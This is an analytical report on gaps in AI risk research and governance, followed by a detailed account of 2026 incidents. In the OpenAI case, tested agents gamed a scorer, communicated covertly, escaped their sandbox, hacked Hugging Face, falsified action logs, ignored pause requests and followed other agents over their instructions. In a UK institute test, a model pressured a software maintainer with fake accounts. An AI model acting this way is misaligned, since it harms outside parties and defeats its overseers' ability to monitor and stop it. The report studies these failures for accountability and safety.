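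*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for critics who say that safety research ignores AI in everyday use. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. A language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. They also did less research on bias, leaving it almost entirely to universities.

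Strauss and colleagues also searched all the titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses and harms after release. These topics accounted for about 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The table shows some of these topics. Each institution gets credit only for its share of a jointly written paper, and the last two columns show the counts divided by the total number of papers.

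| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

The 4 percent figure is less damning than it may seem because it is a share of all generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Safety and reliability made up only 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of university papers, so work on existential risk can't have displaced more than a small part of the total. Most company papers covered other subjects, such as making models more capable. The keyword search may also have missed relevant papers. Its medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician",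 so it might not have found a study that mentioned only patients.

Even with these reservations, some gaps are striking. Strauss and colleagues found no papers in their sample on addiction to chatbots or on relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over self-harm among teenagers. They found only four on moderation and filtering, which are among the main safeguards in products people use.

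### What published lists of risks include

The expert panel's 24 risks came from a catalogue that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled in *The AI risk repository* (2026). They searched academic databases and preprint servers in April 2024, used software to prioritise which of 17,288 records to screen, and kept adding documents that experts recommended until December 2025. The catalogue contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, which are documents that classify the dangers of AI. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 risks. Supplementary tables in the 2024 preprint give the share of frameworks that mention each risk.

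| Risk | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| Misaligned goals | 49% |
| Power centralisation | 41% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

More of these lists mention discrimination, privacy and unreliable systems than mention misaligned goals. The larger gap is in structural risk. Only a fifth include competitive dynamics, which experts rated about as severe as any risk in the catalogue. Even fewer include interactions between AI systems, which can cause harm even when each system works as intended.

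These shares are a poor guide to effort, because an author can list a risk in one sentence but studying it takes money and staff. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single category of risk, which removes much of the specialist work on both misalignment and bias. The repository records how often frameworks mention a risk, but not how likely or severe it is.

The frameworks place 62 percent of their risks after deployment and only 13 percent before it, while Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrate on work before release. These findings are compatible, because a faulty product usually causes harm after release even if the best chance to prevent it came earlier. Together they suggest a specific weakness, which is that researchers mostly look for harm in the laboratory even though they expect most of it to occur in use.

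### What incident databases count

Records of actual harm might seem a better guide to priorities than researchers' lists. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, groups published reports of harm into numbered incidents. It is growing quickly, and Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 148 new incidents added between May and July 2026. The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker uses language models to sort the reports into the same categories as the frameworks, because there are now too many for people to classify by hand (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

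Malicious use is the largest category of incidents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* assigned 35 percent of all incidents to malicious actors and 22 percent to failures and limitations of AI systems. Malicious actors accounted for 57 percent of incidents from 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents, or about 27 percent of the whole database, but they account for only 5 percent of the risks in the 74 frameworks. If incident counts are a fair guide, researchers' lists give too little space to fraud. Fraud is a present harm but not an ordinary failure, because the tools often do what the criminal wants.

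Incident counts are not a fair guide, though, because an event enters the database only if somebody notices it and reports it publicly. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), an analysis of the database, treats its records as a sample of publicly visible failures rather than a complete count.

A victim of a deepfake scam can go to the police or a reporter, but a company that skips a safety check and gets away with it has a strong incentive not to disclose it. Suppose that each happens 1,000 times in a year, and that reporters learn of 10 percent of the scams but only 0.5 percent of the skipped checks. A database compiled from their reports would contain 100 scams and 5 skipped checks.

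Only 2 percent of the recorded incidents happened before deployment, and this kind of bias probably partly explains the low share. The public knows about OpenAI's 2019 incident with a reversed reward signal because the researchers chose to describe it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also draws its cases from the news, so agreement between the two collections would not be independent confirmation.

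Changes over time are also easy to misread. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. But that share can fall while the number of such failures grows, as it would if they rose from 50 of 100 incidents to 60 of 240. The surge in reports about fake video, voices and images could have had this effect by raising the total.

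Even a complete count of incidents would not measure their severity. A thousand small frauds may do less damage than one failure in a hospital system. No database could contain a human extinction, so its absence from the records is not evidence that it is unlikely. Incident records are most useful for finding recurring faults and tracing which of them could have led to something worse.

### Did attention to present harms fall after 2023?

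Warnings about extinction multiplied in the spring of 2023, with the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction risk. If these warnings drew attention away from present harms, attention to those harms should have fallen afterwards, or grown more slowly than it would have otherwise.

The share of AI risk frameworks that cover discrimination and toxicity has barely changed, and neither has the share that cover privacy and security. In 2024, when the MIT repository held 43 frameworks, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported shares of 71 percent and 68 percent. After Slattery and colleagues added 31 frameworks, most of them from 2024 or 2025, the shares were 70 and 67 percent.

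Critics of AI's present harms didn't lose their funding either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but the groups might still have raised somewhat more without the warnings.

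President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later was narrower, and three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers said national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

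The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, and explains this partly by citing that summit's declaration, which emphasised risks at the frontier of AI. This is unusually direct evidence that a framing affected which risks an official document covers. However, the 2025 edition grew out of the same summit, so the declaration didn't compel the narrower scope.

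The best way to measure changes in press coverage would be to count news stories by topic before and after the spring of 2023. Incident databases are a rough substitute because they depend heavily on the news. The share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so reporters evidently continued to cover at least one present harm. The databases leave out opinion pieces and interviews, where most talk of extinction would appear, so they can't show how the balance between coverage of present harms and coverage of extinction changed.

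The clearest decline is in companies' research on bias. It coincided with the warnings about extinction and the race to sell chatbots, and Strauss and colleagues attribute it to both.

### The dangers that rules name

Most rules on AI deal with fairly conventional subjects. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to compare about 1,000 governance documents, mostly proposals from the US federal government, with its 24 risks. The documents most often covered security flaws, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency. Power centralisation and environmental harm were among the least covered. The language model tended to overstate the coverage in documents that used governance vocabulary, so governance failure's high ranking may be an error.

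Three prominent measures on the most advanced AI have a different emphasis.

| Measure | Dangers it names | Closest framing | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), safety chapter | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Misuse and the single-optimiser picture | Discrimination, overreliance and concentrated power are not among the four risks that developers must always assess |
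| California's SB 53 (2025) | Help with the same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; models that evade control | Misuse and the single-optimiser picture | Gradual harm, and most accidents in which a model neither escapes control nor commits a crime |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed in 2026) | Superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits | The single-optimiser picture | Fraud, bias and accidents involving systems that remain legal |

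The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Under that chapter, developers should also look for large-scale risks beyond the four named dangers, such as major accidents, discrimination and threats to privacy. They can't skip the four, but they could cover the search for other risks in a single paragraph.

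SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The "single incident" requirement excludes Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe almost by definition. A small fault such as a skipped check still matters under the law if it could let a model escape control. But if a model running a chemical plant misread a sensor and the resulting leak killed 60 people, the accident would probably fall outside the definition, because the model would not have helped to make a weapon, evaded anyone's control or done anything resembling theft or murder.

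Both measures nevertheless use remedies from the accident model. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The EU code calls for companies to report serious incidents and maintain a healthy risk culture. A company that builds a reporting system out of fear of a rogue model could also use that system for ordinary failures, although neither measure requires it to report most of them.

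The proposed ban is the clearest example of the single-optimiser picture in legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, it would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objects that the ban would criminalise today's AI. With a narrow list of precursor traits, developers may come close to superintelligence before the law stops them, while a broad list would prohibit useful products that nobody has shown to be dangerous. People who believe there is no second chance will accept the broad list. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the process most likely to give one system or company an overwhelming lead.

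A danger missing from one law may be covered by other rules. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and the MIT AI Risk Repository estimates that 26 percent of recorded incidents would fall into that category. California likewise has separate laws on deepfakes. The more serious gap is that an ordinary mistake by a very capable general-purpose model may fall outside one law because it is accidental, and outside another because the model isn't limited to a specific use.

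### Framing, money or ease of measurement

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps in company research to commercial incentives and to ideas about existential risk, which place the danger in the model itself rather than in how people use it. Their counts can't separate these causes, but some details fit commercial incentives better. The share of papers on factual and coding errors is about twice as large at companies as at universities, while the share on misinformation is only about a third as large. A preoccupation with extinction would not obviously produce that difference, but commercial incentives could, because paying customers notice wrong answers, while most of the damage from misinformation falls on other people.

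Persuasion is an even better test, because companies already recognise it as a danger in the documents they publish with new models, and it fits the fear of a superintelligence that talks its way out of confinement. Yet Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on the whole group of topics that includes persuasion, so framing is a poor explanation for the gap. Fear of lawsuits is a better one, because a study showing that a chatbot manipulates its users could become evidence in court. Companies may also have done the research and kept it private.

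Ease of measurement explains much of what universities study. A researcher can add noise to a standard set of images and record the drop in accuracy the same day, which helps explain the largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. Nobody has a comparable test for whether AI is concentrating power. Deployment is hard to study because companies hold the records of how people use their products and seldom share them. University researchers face this obstacle whatever they believe about superintelligence, and they gave deployment topics only a slightly larger share of their papers than companies did.

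Funders' beliefs also matter, but they don't determine results. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and a major funder of work on existential risk, paid for the MIT repository. But the repository's most frequently mentioned risk is discrimination, and Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the research. A funder can still have a large influence by choosing which projects to fund, and a count of published papers doesn't show which applications it turned down.

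Strauss and colleagues propose a reform that would also help separate these explanations. They want companies to give verified academics limited samples of usage records, with deeper access for accredited auditors and legal protection for companies that take part. If research on one company's deployed products grew much faster than research on its competitors' products after the company opened its records, lack of access would have been a large part of the problem. If researchers had the records and still chose other subjects, funding and framing would be more likely causes.

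## The 2026 testing incidents and the dispute over their cause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People have called the event a security breach, a case of misalignment, a rogue AI and a failure of management. They mostly agree about what happened, so their disagreement shows what each framing adds to the facts.

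### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task gave an agent a program to attack and one specified weakness to use. To pass, the agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It also ran them without some of the safeguards its products have, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone.

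Many of the tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved using the specified weakness, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent). OpenAI's figure may be lower because its version of the test checked only the flag, so a model could pass without using the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another through an internal service for downloading software. They also reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

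Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

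Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper online, and they concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents' joint work went into deceiving that scorer, and METR thinks they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags and gained nothing from the attack.

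The agents used passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, then exploited flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its dataset servers, copied four private code repositories and made some private data public. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies, and took control of parts of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

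### The warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
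| 5 July | After an outage, evidence that agents had administrator control of the download service | Closed the known flaw, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

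*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, calls the incidents a 64-day sequence of operational failures. Its timeline makes the June alert look clearer than it was, because it lists the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June. METR counted them between 8 and 13 July, so the staff who dealt with the alert had less information. But OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

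### From security incident to misalignment

On 5 July OpenAI treated the problem as a break-in. Responders found the flaw that had given the agents control, closed it, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This erased the message board as a side effect, because the leaders of the response didn't yet know how significant the messages were. After the fix, the agents still had impossible tasks and plenty of time, and they found another flaw within two days.

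This is fairly direct evidence that a framing can narrow a response. OpenAI similarly concludes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Another, simpler explanation is that the team that had seen the message board in May didn't get the information to the people who needed it in July. Even purely as a security matter, an intruder with administrator control would have justified stopping for more than two days.

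OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and called the event a security incident. A *New York Times* headline dated the next day, cited in EPIC's *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026), described models that "Went Rogue". By late August the emphasis had changed, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named four patterns of misalignment that contributed: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

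OpenAI also called the July incident a "warning shot", yet its technical report, published the same day, described an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. That combination may have been rare, but the evidence from training supports the first description more than the second because similar behaviour had appeared before. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also increased. Other developers have seen similar behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked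 results.

### Who answers for a "rogue" agent

Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". They argue that a model's output results from decisions people made, and that the incident was a conventional failure of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that an investigation that starts with the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself. Krueger made a similar complaint about the word "accident".

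Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, takes the same side. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he said he would keep resisting the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*). He added that in many cases where companies said agents had broken loose, the records would show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

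The claim about instructions doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack. METR found that under the instructions, agents could use only the specified weakness and would fail if they did anything else. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Ferguson was answering a question about a different case, involving an Australian government website, and he didn't say that every agent had followed orders. His conclusion doesn't depend on that claim either, because a dog's owner can be liable for a bite without having ordered the dog to attack.

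The distinction may matter more in criminal law. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who pointed out that the main US law against hacking covers only intentional access. If nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, that law may not apply, although consumer protection law still could. Nguyen and colleagues are therefore right that an account centred on the agents can help a company. But that doesn't make the account false, and legislators could address the problem with a rule on reckless testing that applies regardless of intent.

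The FTC has begun to use its existing powers. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the agency opened an investigation a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the investigation covers Anthropic and METR as well as OpenAI.

### The single-optimiser picture

Some of what the agents did is close to what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. While trying to pass a test, they collected credentials, computing power and control over shared systems. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Some agents learned to falsify the record of their actions.

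However, the attack involved hundreds of agents with different tasks, not a single agent. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Several volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own task or crash, so that others could learn from the result. That looks like the opposite of self-preservation, the first item on Bostrom's list. Someone could reply that the collective was the real optimiser and that sacrificing a member served its goal. Even then, that goal was to pass a test, and activity fell sharply when most of the coordinating agents stopped running on 12 July.

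The agents also made little effort to hide their aims from people. They wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, and in the cases METR saw, they altered records to fool the automated scorer. METR doesn't know why the agents assumed that nobody would score their reasoning. If they had expected someone to read it, they might have written something else, so their openness gives only limited reassurance about later models.

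### The accident model

Accident theory explains well how ordinary choices combined. OpenAI had reasons to let agents install software and run for a long time, and to switch off product safeguards while testing their abilities. Together with impossible tasks, these choices gave thousands of agents the motive, time and means to look for a way out. OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. The July outage resembles the incident at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, a near miss that people investigated without learning its most important lesson.

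The agents don't fit the usual idea of a fault. When OpenAI closed one route, they searched for another, and many knew they were not supposed to. Their failures also went in the same direction. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon took part. This doesn't show low error-incoherence, because that measure compares separate runs and these agents were persuading one another. For example, one agent paused because it recognised that the task didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had received permission.

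OpenAI gives several examples of agents that refused to take part in the attack or objected to particular tactics, which show that the training had some effect. But METR concludes that such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did. That is a fairer summary, since nearly every agent on the board joined the attack.

### Institutions and competition

The record of decisions closely fits an institutional explanation. Staff saw the behaviour in May, June and early July, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. There was no clear rule about who could stop a test, and news of the message board didn't reach the people responsible for security.

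There is much less evidence that competition was to blame. No published account establishes why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that its later safety work came at significant cost and delayed its research, so stopping plainly sets a developer back, but that doesn't show what anyone was thinking in July. Records of the decisions made then might, and the official investigations could obtain them.

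An explanation based only on management also leaves out what the agents did. Managers chose the conditions, but they didn't choose an attack on Hugging Face, which apparently nobody foresaw. Better managers would have stopped the tests in May, but they would still have had to decide what to do with a model that responded to an impossible task by breaking into other computers.

### Ordinary technology

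The breach seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit a system's power rather than rely on its goals. The agents shared one set of credentials, could all reach the same service, and ran without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face ended the attack with an ordinary security measure, cutting off the agents' access.

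The incident does more to weaken their argument that an owner would notice a dangerous system's early misbehaviour and stop it. The owner, OpenAI, noticed the early misbehaviour, but the tests continued. They could fairly reply that OpenAI was still testing the research model and never planned to release it. But the model did its damage during testing, before anyone had trusted it with important work.

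The speed and scale also look less ordinary. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. Security staff have always dealt with intruders who look for a second way in, but rarely with hundreds working at once from inside the organisation's laboratory.

### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI's August plan covered containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Each framing would have started somewhere different.

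| Framing | First repair | OpenAI's closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Single-optimiser picture | Stop using the model, and find out why training produced this behaviour | Stopped training the model and locked it away; began rewarding models that identify a broken task or stop safely |
| Accident model | Isolate agents from one another, and stop a test when an alarm has no clear explanation | Separate layers of isolation; responders should pause an activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes |
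| Institutions and competition | Give someone outside the project the power to stop it, and make the company pay for harm | Clearer internal rules on who can stop a run; review by an internal safety group and a board committee |
| Ordinary technology | Apply the safeguards from released products to internal tests, and cut unnecessary access | Monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools; tighter limits on internet access |

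The plan draws on every framing, which is sensible when nobody knows which fix will work. It is weakest on institutions, because OpenAI holds all the new powers to stop a test and none of the measures would make the company bear more of the cost of harm to others.

In OpenAI's tests after the incident, the system prompt and other controls from its products reduced a model's tendency to break into infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This is one of OpenAI's more reassuring results, but even a large reduction may not prevent an attack like this, because a few agents are enough to start one. As a hypothetical example, if a developer runs 20,000 agents and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting up a message board, about 20 would do so. If the developer cuts each agent's chance a hundredfold, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one will, and others may then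 join it.

OpenAI had also paused some training in August. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Containment had failed again less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan. The company reacted more strongly than in July, when it restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of a service. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone who holds the single-optimiser picture would still object that OpenAI has not accepted a halt, because it can end its own pause.

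### Two comparisons

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had an incident in July. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, and one model was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because the institute had left internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off.

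If the models had similar numbers of runs, the concentration in one model suggests that its training mattered as well as the test conditions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is strong evidence against the most innocent explanation, that the model had mistaken a real person for part of an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or only better at recognising tests.

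Anthropic also had four incidents in 2026, after an evaluation partner misconfigured a test. This case is the closest of the three to an ordinary failure, since the partner's mistake came first. But correcting the configuration wouldn't explain why a model behaved badly when the mistake gave it the chance. Containment was inadequate for a different reason in each case: OpenAI's agents broke through it, the institute had chosen to allow internet access, and Anthropic's partner made an error. A developer that learned only to avoid the previous mistake would therefore probably fail to prevent the next one.

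### What case reports can establish

Each of several causes seems to have been necessary for the Hugging Face attack. Far fewer agents would have gone looking for help if none of their tasks had been impossible, and they couldn't have pooled their discoveries so easily without a shared service. A model trained to stop when stuck might have ignored both the impossible tasks and the service, and a longer halt in July would have prevented the attack at least for a time. If removing any one of these causes would have prevented the attack, nobody can divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100. But it does make sense to ask which cause is easiest to remove and which would matter most next time.

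Some of these judgements are guesses about events that didn't happen. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have caught the attack, but it had improved those monitors after studying the attack. The improvement is a good reason to use them, but the estimate isn't a fair test of how they would handle something new.

People with a stake in the outcome also wrote much of the record. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR formally gives 26 June as the starting date, but almost all its evidence dates from 7 July or later. The warning in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's investigation were out of scope. As a result, outsiders examined the agents, while OpenAI alone described most of its staff's decisions. Nguyen and colleagues worry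 about this imbalance.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, and it asked METR to add a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important without an acknowledgement. METR also wanted developers to keep inviting outside investigators, and it says this affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

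In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. Nguyen and colleagues consider the dismissals telling because the three had raised concerns about internal processes. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what either side has published, but it may make other employees less willing to talk to investigators.

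The two main reports differ on the results of agents' attempts to manipulate records of their actions, which matters for future oversight. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it reviewed, in which agents had falsified some of their recorded actions. All were small and obvious trials. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

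METR also had too much material to read, so it relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that its agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed, and it couldn't rule out that its agents had misled it.

METR now wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. In this case it could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had encrypted the research model and cut off access to it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also ruled out replaying the attack with it, which is how the UK institute tested its explanations.
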